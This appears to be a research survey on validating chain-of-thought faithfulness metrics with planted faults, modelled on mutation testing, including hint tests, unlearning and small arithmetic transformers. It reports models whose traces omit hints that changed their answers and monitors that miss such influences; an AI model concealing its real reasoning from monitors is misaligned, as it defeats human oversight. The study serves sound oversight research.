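# Validating reasoning-faithfulness metrics with planted faults of known effect

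## Reasoning traces, faithfulness metrics and mutation testing

Many language models write out their working before they answer a question. People read this text, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, to learn why a model answered as it did. A *faithfulness metric* scores a trace, or one step in it, for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. Such metrics often disagree, and for an ordinary trace nobody knows the correct score. A researcher can test a metric by deliberately changing a model, a prompt or a trace so that the trace becomes unfaithful in a known way, then checking whether the metric detects this. The deliberate change is called a *planted fault*. The idea comes from mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s in which software engineers add bugs to a program to check whether their tests detect them.

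Faithfulness metrics matter because some research depends on reasoning traces being faithful. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, the latest from June 2025. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers make a central claim that would fail if the traces did not reflect the models' actual reasoning.

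### Faithfulness, plausibility, correctness and monitorability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and much later work adopts this definition. For example, a model might be asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a question from Barez and colleagues. The model writes that the hypotenuse is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the perimeter is therefore 30. The trace is faithful if the model worked out the 13 that way and used it to get the answer. If the model instead recalled the answer from its training data and the written derivation played no part, the trace is unfaithful, even though every line of it is true.

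A reader cannot tell these cases apart, because the text is the same in both. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a reason for it. The worst outcome may be a reason that convinces the judge but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

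Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose the model writes 16 for the hypotenuse instead of 13. If it adds 16 to the two legs and answers 33, the trace is wrong but faithful. If it answers 30, some unwritten computation must have supplied the 13, so the trace is also unfaithful. Barez and colleagues call this second case silent error correction and cite earlier studies that found it in real models. They accept that a faithful trace may contain bad reasoning, since the model itself may reason badly. But they also list soundness among four properties that they consider jointly necessary for faithfulness. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and the first fits the definition of faithfulness better.

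No reasoning trace can record everything that happens inside a model. Barez and colleagues require only that a trace work as a simplified causal account, naming the factors that mattered and how they led to the answer. This standard does not settle which factors matter enough to mention, and a trace that omits one may be incomplete without being false. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable for similar reasons, and called for a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no judgment. A researcher who plants a hidden influence and calls the trace unfaithful for omitting it has already decided that the influence belonged there.

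*Monitorability* is "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", a definition that *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) takes from Guan and colleagues. The monitor, which reads the trace, may be a person or another model, and the property may be anything from cheating on a coding task to relying on a patient's sex in a diagnosis. A trace can therefore be monitorable for one behaviour and not for another, or by a strong monitor and not by a weak one.

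Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that evidence for faithfulness does not settle monitorability. They had an open-weight model analyse code for security holes, and located a direction in its internal activations that tracked whether the trace identified a vulnerability. Neutralising this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that something corresponding to the written step influenced the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 0.53. The jury's failure does not prove that the trace misreported the computation.

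### How the main metrics work

The simplest tests alter the trace and compare the answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran four of them on a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). For *truncation*, they cut each trace after every sentence and asked for the final answer immediately. If the answer is already fixed after one sentence of five, the other four look like reasoning written after the fact. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. For *added mistakes*, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model then continued the trace and answered. If the answer does not change, this suggests that the model did not use the trace to reach it.

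The *filler tokens* test checks whether a trace helps only because the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy, which is evidence against that idea. The *paraphrasing* test checks whether a trace carries information in its exact wording, in a code that people cannot read. They had a model reword the trace without access to the question, and accuracy hardly changed. They meant each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to certify a trace. Later users have been less cautious. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, for example, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use filler to judge single traces: they replace the whole trace with three dots and count it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

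Truncation, added mistakes and the single-trace use of filler all assume that if a model's answer stays the same when its trace is damaged, the model was not using the trace. This assumption is unreliable when the question is easy. On one of the science sets, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% both with and without a trace, so an unchanged answer may only mean that the model could answer from the question alone. Deleting a step from the trace also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model can supply the missing step from its weights.

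In the *hint test*, the researcher adds something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer and checks whether the trace admits it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test for chains of thought in 2023. By Barez and colleagues' account, they arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer always stood in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern without mentioning it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the bias pointed to wrong answers. Zaman and Srivastava set out a common version step by step:

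1. The model answers a question in the ordinary way.
2. The researcher picks one of the other options at random and prepends a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. The model writes a new trace and a new answer, and the researcher keeps only the cases where it has switched to the hinted option.
4. Another language model judges whether the trace mentions the hint. If it does not, the trace is unfaithful.

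Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of traces as unfaithful for every kind of hint. They object to the last step, which treats an omission as a falsehood. When they drew many traces for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9 for one model, so there the omission looks more like compression. Extra samples made little difference for hints in the form of metadata or small black squares. The test is also valid only if the model recognises the hint as an influence, because it cannot report one that it does not recognise.

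*Simulatability* starts from the use that a reader gets out of an explanation. If the explanation shows how the model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do on a similar question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a second model the original question, the answer and a slightly altered question, and ask it to predict the new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is

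normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Across 18 models and seven datasets, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and the reported conclusion was the same when reasoning traces replaced explanations written for users. The procedure also finds individual failures. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 let four men die and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes of the two groups were swapped.

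The score assumes that the predictor uses the explanation, but it may not. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied text classifiers and found that a simulator given only the task description and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Subtracting a baseline helps, but the result still depends on the simulator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes explanations that helped weak simulators and misled strong ones. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a rigged system that highlights random content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with it, even though it would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

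CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, needs no edits to the question or the trace. It uses the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each input word raises or lowers the probability of an output, averaged over many subsets of the other words. The method computes these contributions for the answer and for the explanation, averaging over every word the model writes, and compares the two profiles. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score near 1 means that the same input words drove the answer and the explanation. The assumption is that a faithful explanation must draw on the input in much the same proportions as the answer does. Parcalabescu and Frank call this condition necessary but not sufficient. Two computations can give the same words similar weight and still use them differently. They say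 that their score, like all the tests before it, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness.

The last family changes the model itself. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposed FUR, which takes one sentence of the trace and trains the model until that sentence becomes less likely, in effect erasing its content from the weights. The model then answers the question without a trace. If erasing any one step changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful. To guard against general damage to the model, two checks confirm that the step became less probable and that answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. For Llama-3-8B on one science dataset, the probability of the erased steps fell by 43% on average, and 98.3% of the unrelated answers stayed the same.

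FUR assumes that the erasure removes the targeted knowledge and little else, and that the model uses the same knowledge to answer with a trace as without one. Under those assumptions, a flipped answer is good evidence that the trace is faithful. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the erasure may have missed its target, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the trace may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore present the score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

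### Why ordinary traces cannot settle the matter

When two of these metrics give conflicting results for a trace, human readers cannot settle which is right, because they can judge only whether the trace is plausible. If they already understood the model's reasoning, they would not need the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. Knowing the right answer to the question does not help either, because a faithful trace may lead to a wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that they have no independent view of the model's real reasoning, and that without one they cannot say how much weight each of their four tests deserves.

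Faithfulness tests can disagree widely. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. For one Llama 2 model on one dataset, the share of explanations that passed as faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, shows how this happens, because its answers barely respond to edits of any kind. On that dataset, neither adding hints nor cutting the trace ever changed its answers, so all of its explanations passed the hint test and failed the truncation test. Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to traces that had failed the hint test, leaving out those FUR can't handle. For one of their three models, at least half of the traces tested contained a faithful step according to FUR in every setting.

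Experiments that vary the input give firmer evidence, but only about groups of traces. Bürger and colleagues compare how often a model gives a particular answer with and without an attribute in the prompt. If the rates are 50% with the attribute and 30% without it, the attribute influenced at least (50 − 30) / 50, or 40%, of those answers in the first condition. On a hard medical task, they found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that the model could not have reached without a trace, and that the traces almost never mentioned this influence. The result does not identify which diagnoses were influenced, so it cannot show whether a metric's result for any single trace was correct.

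The remaining option is to check one metric against another, as Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) did carefully in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They tested whether their new metrics ranked two models in the same order as the hint test, in which the models' traces mentioned following a hint 89.4% and 54.3% of the time. One metric, which measures how far the answer shifts when the model cannot attend to its trace, gave the opposite order, and they rejected it as unreliable on its own. They may well be right, but anyone who shares Zaman and Srivastava's doubts about the hint test has little reason to prefer it to the rejected metric. In its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

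*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) takes a more promising approach. It uses a language model to grade traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether all the necessary steps are on the page. To check the grader, the researchers damaged good traces by encoding the text, swapping in nonsense words, or deleting an important step. Because they had done the damage themselves, they knew the grades should fall, and the grades did. Legibility and coverage are properties of the text, so a researcher can damage them by editing it. Damaging faithfulness is harder because it requires changing how the text relates to a computation that nobody can fully read.

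### Mutation testing

Software engineers have long lived with a version of this problem. When a program passes all its tests, either the program is right or the tests are weak, and the pass alone does not show which. Mutation testing examines the tests. The engineer makes a copy of the program with one small deliberate error, a *mutant*, and runs the tests on the copy. Here is a program in three lines that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

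```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

An *operator* is a rule for making mutants, such as "replace one comparison sign with another". That rule can change the second line to `if a < b: return a`, so that the mutant returns the smaller number. A test that requires `larger(4, 4)` to equal 4 does not detect this error, because both the original and the mutant pass. A test that requires `larger(3, 5)` to equal 5 does detect it, because the original returns 5 and the mutant returns 3. Testers say that the second test has *killed* the mutant.

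The same operator can also turn `>` into `>=`. The program then returns `a` instead of `b` when the two are equal, which makes no difference to the result. This is an *equivalent mutant*: it behaves exactly like the original, and no test can kill it. It would be unfair to mark a test suite down for missing it, so the usual score leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

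If six of ten mutants are detected and two of the others are equivalent to the original program, the mutation score is 6 / 8, or 75%. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) uses this formula, which excludes equivalent mutants from the denominator. Some papers, including *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024), divide by all the mutants, which would give 60% here and make a perfect score impossible. The difference matters because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and a planted fault can likewise leave a model's computation unchanged.

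A high mutation score is useful only if real bugs resemble mutants in the respects that matter. The argument that they do goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) and rests on two hypotheses. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch all simple faults also catch most complex ones.

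In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, the same three researchers and Timothy Budd state the competent programmer hypothesis more formally, as the claim that a programmer who understands the task well will write a program that is either correct or "close" to correct. *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) describes this programmer as someone who has the right idea but slips while turning it into code. Even for ordinary software, the evidence for the hypothesis is "not conclusive", according to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021).

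The hypothesis has no obvious counterpart for reasoning traces. Nobody has shown that an unfaithful trace is typically a faithful one with a slip in it. When a model recalls an answer and then writes a derivation, the whole derivation played no part in producing the answer. Mutation testing also guards against tests that fail every program, because a test can kill a mutant only if the original program passes it. Faithfulness metrics lack this safeguard. A metric that calls every trace unfaithful would detect every planted fault, and its error would show only on traces known to be faithful, the *controls*.

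The parallel is otherwise close. The metric corresponds to the test suite, a model or trace with a planted fault to the mutant, and the share of valid planted faults the metric detects to the mutation score. Can planted faults calibrate faithfulness metrics as mutants calibrate test suites?

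## Choosing what to alter and what to test

Engineers check a program's tests by planting faults in the program and seeing whether the tests catch them. A researcher can check a faithfulness metric in the same way, by altering the model, its prompt or its trace. The result shows how well the metric works, but not how faithful the model normally is.

| Software testing | Metric validation | Where the likeness fails |
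|---|---|---|
| Original program | A model with its prompt and trace, ideally one known to be faithful | No correct original exists to check against |
| Mutant | The same case with a planted fault | The trace may still be faithful after the change |
| Test suite | The faithfulness metric | Engineers can add a test for each missed mutant; a metric is usually one fixed procedure |
| Detection: the original passes a test and the mutant fails it | The metric scores the faulty case lower than the control | The score is a noisy number, so a second run may reverse the verdict |
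| Mutation score | Share of valid planted faults that the metric detects | The share means little without the false alarms on controls |

Mutation testing of neural networks is noisy because training the same network twice gives two different networks. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) replicated the procedure of DeepCrime, a mutation tool that compares 20 trained copies of the original network with 20 of the mutant and reports a kill if their accuracies differ by enough. When both groups were unaltered networks, the procedure still reported a kill 6% of the time. The rate rose to 13% when about 3% of the training data was deleted and to 45% when 9% was deleted, and it reached 100% only when 31% was deleted. Tambon and colleagues conclude that testers should estimate the probability of a kill instead of recording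 whether one happened. Similarly, a faithfulness metric that flags a planted fault in 13% of runs has barely detected it if the metric also flags 6% of runs with no fault.

The result also depends on what counts as killing a mutant. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) lists four definitions in use for neural networks. One requires a statistically significant change in accuracy over the whole test set, while another requires only one input where the mutant's output differs.

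Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, apply mutation testing to the rubrics that language models use to grade answers. They damage a good answer and count the defect as detected if the total score, or the score on any one rubric item, falls by a set amount. If neither falls that far, they score the answer three more times and take the majority verdict. Rechecking only the misses suits their aim of finding gaps in a rubric, but it would bias a validation study toward detection because chance detections are never corrected.

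The lack of a correct original is a deeper problem. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, studied metrics for heat maps that show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. Since nobody has the true heat map, they tested only whether the metrics were reliable. They altered the image or the classifier, since they could check how those changes affected the prediction. They required a metric's score to hold steady under minor changes and to move under disruptive ones. They accept that this cannot show whether a metric measures what it is supposed to, which is what planted faults are meant to show.

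### Panichella and Liem's criticism

In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Annibale Panichella and Cynthia Liem argue that many so-called mutation tests of machine-learning systems confuse the program with its tests. They compare training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and revise the program until it passes. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the trained model is the program, and the labelled training examples are the tests. On this view, a common operator that mislabels some training examples alters the tests rather than the program. Only operators that change a trained model, such as by altering its weights, clearly fit classical mutation testing.

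This objection is weaker for faithfulness metrics, because the metric is separate from the model and its training data. A researcher can plant a fault by retraining a model on altered data without touching the metric. The problem returns when the metric makes the same kind of change as the fault. In the hint test, for example, the hint is both the planted fault and the first step of the metric, so planted hints cannot check that test independently. Likewise, if a researcher plants an error in a trace and then applies the added-mistakes test, the outcome depends on how the two errors interact.

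Panichella and Liem also point out that nobody has defined a "small" mutant for machine learning. Retraining on identical data is not a mutation, yet it may change a model considerably, while noise on a few pixels may have no effect. The same criticism applies to metric validation, since a one-sentence hint can change a model's answer and a rewrite of half the trace can leave it unchanged. Measuring size by effect does not solve the problem. Hedström and colleagues call a change minor if the predicted class stays the same, but two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and a faithfulness metric is supposed to detect that difference.

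Their next objection is that "close to the correct version" has no clear meaning for a learned model, since even a perfect test score does not guarantee the intended behaviour. This matters less here because a control has to be faithful but need not be correct. Even a model that gets every question wrong will do if the researcher knows how it reaches its answers, but finding that out is the difficult part.

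Panichella and Liem's doubts about realism are harder to answer. One operator duplicates a layer of a trained network, which no training procedure would do by accident. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared mutants with 86 real bugs. Mutants made by altering a trained model, the approach that best fits the classical pattern, resembled the bugs less closely than mutants made before training by altering the data or the training code. The bugs included unsuitable loss functions and poor training data but not unfaithful reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that training a fault into a language model gives a more realistic case than editing its weights.

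### A fault in the trace, the model or the prompt

Editing the trace is the easiest option. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models on expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19, for which the model should write 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96 (−1 modulo 97). Suppose a researcher replaces the 18 with 40 without changing the model. If the model now answers 21, it has computed the answer from the written step, which is called *stepwise reasoning*. If it still answers 96, it has computed the answer directly from the question, which is called *skip-step reasoning*.

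The researcher knows exactly what changed and which answer each way of reasoning would give, but the edit has not made the stepwise model's trace unfaithful. The step 40 − 19 is wrong, yet the model did use it to get 21. A metric that gives this step a high score is right, and counting that score as a missed fault penalises the metric for a correct result. The skip-step model's trace is unfaithful, but it was already unfaithful when it contained the correct 18. Corrupting the text can show how a model uses its trace, which the researcher needs to know before labelling it.

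Larger models can also repair a damaged trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes gave the right final answer after a corrupted trace even when the researchers had removed the question. Without the question, these models could not have solved the problem afresh. An unchanged answer can therefore mean either that the model ignored the error or that it used the trace and corrected the error.

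The position of the error also matters. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, which lowered the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted the closing statement of the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the drop had come from changing the stated answer rather than the reasoning. Garcia also gave models correct steps followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters had accuracy at or near zero, while one with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time, so the same edit can test different things in different models.

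A tester can instead keep the explanation fixed and change the model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing facts in the model. For example, one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

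Both explanations are false and equally plausible, so a metric cannot use truth or plausibility to identify the faithful one. A metric that uses only the text would score the same explanation higher for both copies and would be right for only one. A fault in the model is therefore a much better test of faithfulness than a corrupted trace, provided that the edit changed the fact the model uses. But the test only compares the two explanations, and the better one may still be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer.

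The hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B is an example of a fault in the prompt. Suppose the model answers C without the hint and B with it, and the new trace argues for B without mentioning the professor. The researcher knows that the hint was present and has good reason to think that it changed the answer, although a model that samples its text at random might have switched anyway. The label for the trace is less certain. The researcher does not control the trace, because the model writes it after reading the hint, and labelling it unfaithful means counting an omission as unfaithfulness, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute in their work on the hint test.

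### Planted errors in summaries, diagrams and agent runs

The labelling problem is much easier when faithfulness is a relation between two texts. In research on summaries, "faithful" means that a summary agrees with its source article. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested metrics for this in *BUMP*. They paid people to insert one error into each of a set of news summaries, for example by changing "homegrown players" to "foreign players", and collected 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. The edit itself makes the summary less faithful, and a reader can confirm this by looking at the article, but there is no such check for a reasoning trace.

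BUMP shows that a metric's ranking can depend heavily on the comparison used. In the larger part of the data, BARTScore gave the damaged summary the lower score in 91.9% of pairs, the best result of the 12 metrics, but it ranked only fifth at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries across all the articles. Another metric, Q², ranked second to last on pairs but second on the wider task. Someone who uses a faithfulness metric in practice usually has one trace and no damaged version to compare it with, so a metric's success on pairs may not help them.

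*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct use of mutation testing. It studies language models as judges of software designs drawn as class diagrams. These diagrams show a system's concepts as boxes, with their properties inside, and the relationships between concepts as lines. The judge receives a diagram and a written description of the system, and lists the diagram's errors. Human experts often disagree about such diagrams, so there is no answer key for the judge's list.

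Delcourt and colleagues took 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions and applied 11 operators, each of which adds one defect:

- Five operators follow fixed rules. They remove a class, an attribute or a relationship, add an irrelevant relationship, or reverse an existing one.
- Six operators use a language model to invent a class or an attribute that does not belong. It may be a technical detail, a plausible addition that the description does not support, or something from an unrelated field.

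This gave 547 mutants. Six judges, each combining one of three language models with one of two prompts, listed complaints about them. A mutant counted as killed if any complaint on the judge's list was close enough in meaning to a description of the planted defect. Another model measured this closeness. On 209 hand-labelled judgments, 86% of the kills it reported were real.

The judges caught 82.4% of the mutants overall, but the rate varied widely by mutation operator. They caught 97.8% of attributes from an unrelated field but only 62.3% of missing attributes. Removed classes and relationships were also among the harder defects to catch, with detection rates of about 73% each. Many unfaithful traces leave something out, so if faithfulness metrics behave similarly, testing them with planted faults that are mostly insertions would make them look better than they are.

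To compare these scores with human opinion, four annotators reviewed the judges' complaints about ten undamaged diagrams. Two annotators labelled each of the 428 complaints and agreed on only 65%, with another annotator settling the disputes. Ranking the six judges by share of valid complaints and by mutation score gave the same order for 11 of the 15 possible pairs, with a correlation of 0.62. Delcourt and colleagues take this to support using mutation testing as a cheap substitute for human review. The evidence is thin, because two unrelated rankings would still match on 11 or more of the 15 pairs about 14% of the time.

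The human labels measure how many of a judge's complaints are justified, while the mutation score measures how many planted defects it finds. The judges built on GPT-5 mini found 86.6% of the planted defects, almost the same as the 87.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but only 35.5% of their complaints about undamaged diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7%. Delcourt and colleagues note that a judge that makes many complaints is more likely to hit the planted defect by luck.

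Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, offers a remedy. He built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the rules, then planted single faults in its runs, such as a refund issued without checking that the customer was eligible. He paired every faulty run with the clean run it came from and calculated

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

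Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A language model that read only the customer's request and this reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Its input was identical for the faulty and clean runs, so it could not have detected any of the faults, and its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instruction flagged 99% of the faults across all six types, compared with the larger model's 86%, but it also flagged every clean run.

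## Planting faults in small models trained on arithmetic

Planting a fault of known effect in a large language model is hard because nobody fully knows how the model reasoned to begin with. A small model trained from scratch is easier to control because the researcher writes all of its training data and can choose data that lead the model either to use its written steps or to ignore them. Wang and colleagues did this with expressions such as 2 × 9 − 19, in a task they call *Arithmetic Expression Reasoning*.

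### The task and its two kinds of noise

Every training example is a chain made up of a question, one reasoning step and an answer:

a × b ± c → d ± c → o

The step replaces the product a × b with its value, d, and the answer, o, is the value of the whole expression. The numbers run from 0 to 96, and the arithmetic is modulo 97, so 97 wraps round to 0 and −1 to 96. One example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

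Wang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in two million such chains. Their standard model has only three layers and 101 symbols: the 97 numbers, three operators and the arrow. Training one model, including the measurements made during training, takes about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

They influenced how the model reasons by adding errors to the training data at two rates:

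- *Prompt noise* is the probability of replacing one of the two multiplied numbers in the question with a random number.
- *Reasoning noise* is the probability of replacing d in the step with a random number.

The answer is always the answer to the original question, before any replacement. If prompt noise is 1% and reasoning noise is 10%, the question as written leads to the right answer in about 99% of examples, but the written step does so in only about 90%. Training rewards accurate predictions, so in the long run it favours a model that computes the answer from the question and ignores the step. If the two rates are swapped, it favours stepwise reasoning.

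To find out which kind of reasoning a trained model uses, a researcher replaces the 18 in the step with another number. If the new number is 50, a stepwise model answers 31, but a skip-step model still answers 96.

### Measuring reliance on the step

One of the paper's measures, the *reasoning inconsistency ratio* (RIR), requires no editing of the trace. A model trained with 10% reasoning noise learns to imitate the noise, so it gets d wrong in roughly 10% of the chains it writes itself. The ratio shows how often the answer is right anyway, and it comes in two versions:

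RIR₁ = chains with a wrong step and a right answer / all chains with a wrong step

RIR₂ = chains with a wrong step and a right answer / all chains with a right answer

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, writes a wrong step in 100 of them, and still gives the right answer in 95 of those 100. RIR₁ is 0.95, which is strong evidence of skip-step reasoning. If 985 of the 1,000 answers are right, RIR₂ is 95 / 985, or about 0.10. RIR₂ is low only because the model seldom writes a wrong step, so RIR₁ better indicates how the model reasons.

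The other two measures compare the model's predictions before and after the researcher replaces d with a random number. The *interventional non-flip rate* (INR) is the share of questions for which the most likely answer stays the same. It is near 0 for a stepwise model and near 1 for a skip-step model. The *interventional distribution sensitivity* (IDS) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so IDS is 0 for a model that ignores the step.

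IDS has no fixed upper limit, and it depends on the model's confidence. A model trained without noise scored 24.7. A stepwise model that gives one answer 90% of the probability and spreads the rest evenly would score about 6, although it relies on the step just as completely. IDS scores are therefore hard to compare between models trained at different noise levels.

Wang and colleagues call a model perfectly faithful only if it is stepwise and writes the correct step. This definition mixes faithfulness with correctness, so the labels "stepwise" and "skip-step" are more useful for validating a metric.

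### When models stop using the step

Wang and colleagues trained models at four levels of prompt noise and eight levels of reasoning noise. For each level of prompt noise, RIR₁ and INR stayed close to 0 until reasoning noise reached a critical threshold, then rose sharply. At low noise, the threshold was higher than the prompt noise, so models kept using the step even when the question predicted the answer slightly better. A model trained without noise also reasoned stepwise, although either way of reasoning would have fitted its data perfectly.

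They explain this as a tendency of training to produce simple rules. Computing 18 − 19 from the reasoning step takes one operation, while computing 2 × 9 − 19 from the question takes two. To test the explanation, they used harder questions of the form (a + b) × c − d and lowered the modulus to 29. Computing the answer from the question now took three operations and computing it from the step still took one, so the gap grew from one operation to two. As the explanation predicts, it took more reasoning noise to make models switch to skip-step reasoning.

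To check that the model did not simply prefer the last expression, they trained a model on noise-free chains with the easier expression first, in the order 18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96. Altering the easier expression still changed the predictions strongly, with an IDS of 26.0. The model now skipped the expression immediately before the answer. The paper's results table therefore shows RIR₁ rising from 0 to 1 after the swap, although the text reverses the two values.

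The way a model reasons can also change during training. At 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, a model first learned to put the operators and arrows in the right places, which took about 1,000 training steps. It then went through three modes of reasoning:

| Mode, in order of appearance | Answer after 50 replaces 18 | INR expected in the pure mode | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 31 | Near 0 | About 90% |
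| Mixed | Almost any number from 0 to 96 | Near 0 | About 90% |
| Skip-step | 96 | Near 1 | About 99% |

In the mixed mode, the model gives a confident answer when the question and the step agree. When they conflict, it spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. INR cannot distinguish the mixed mode from stepwise reasoning, because replacing d changes the most likely answer in both. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each model's predictions with those of an ideal stepwise model, an ideal skip-step model and an even spread, and labelled it by the closest match.

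The model's average uncertainty, measured as entropy, rose temporarily in the mixed phase, even though its training error kept falling. Its internal activations also began to differ more between consistent and inconsistent chains. Wang and colleagues interpret this as an early form of self-verification. The model does seem to detect the conflict and become less certain, but its accuracy stayed flat throughout the phase.

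Not every model reaches skip-step reasoning. A model trained with 10% prompt noise and 1% reasoning noise settled into stepwise reasoning. Another, trained with both at 10%, was still in the mixed mode after 62,500 training steps. It had not found the best strategy for that data, which is to give each of the two candidate answers nearly half the probability when the question and the reasoning step conflict.

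Noise levels alone do not determine how a model will reason. When Wang and colleagues generated three training sets with the same settings but different random seeds, the phases began at different times, and the models did not all end in the same mode. A deeper, five-layer model moved into skip-step reasoning so quickly that its entropy never rose noticeably, but the rise returned when they increased the modulus to 113. A researcher who uses this task to plant faults therefore has to check each trained model instead of inferring its label from the noise settings.

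### A misleading result about shortcuts

Another experiment shows how easily a change to a step can fail as a planted fault. Wang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts encourage skip-step reasoning, using chains of the form (a ± b) × c → d × c → o with modulus 38. They singled out questions where c is 0, 2 or 19, because these values narrow down the answer before the model works out d. On these questions, models were more likely to give a right answer after a wrong step, and replacing d changed their predictions less. They conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful.

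These measurements are weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may be true. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a perfectly stepwise model would give the same answer after the replacement. If c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even, so half of all replacements make no difference. By this arithmetic, a perfectly stepwise model would have an INR of about 0.52 on the shortcut questions and 0.08 on the full set. In mutation testing terms, many of the altered steps are equivalent mutants, and they make a faithful model look unfaithful.

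### Using the task to test a metric

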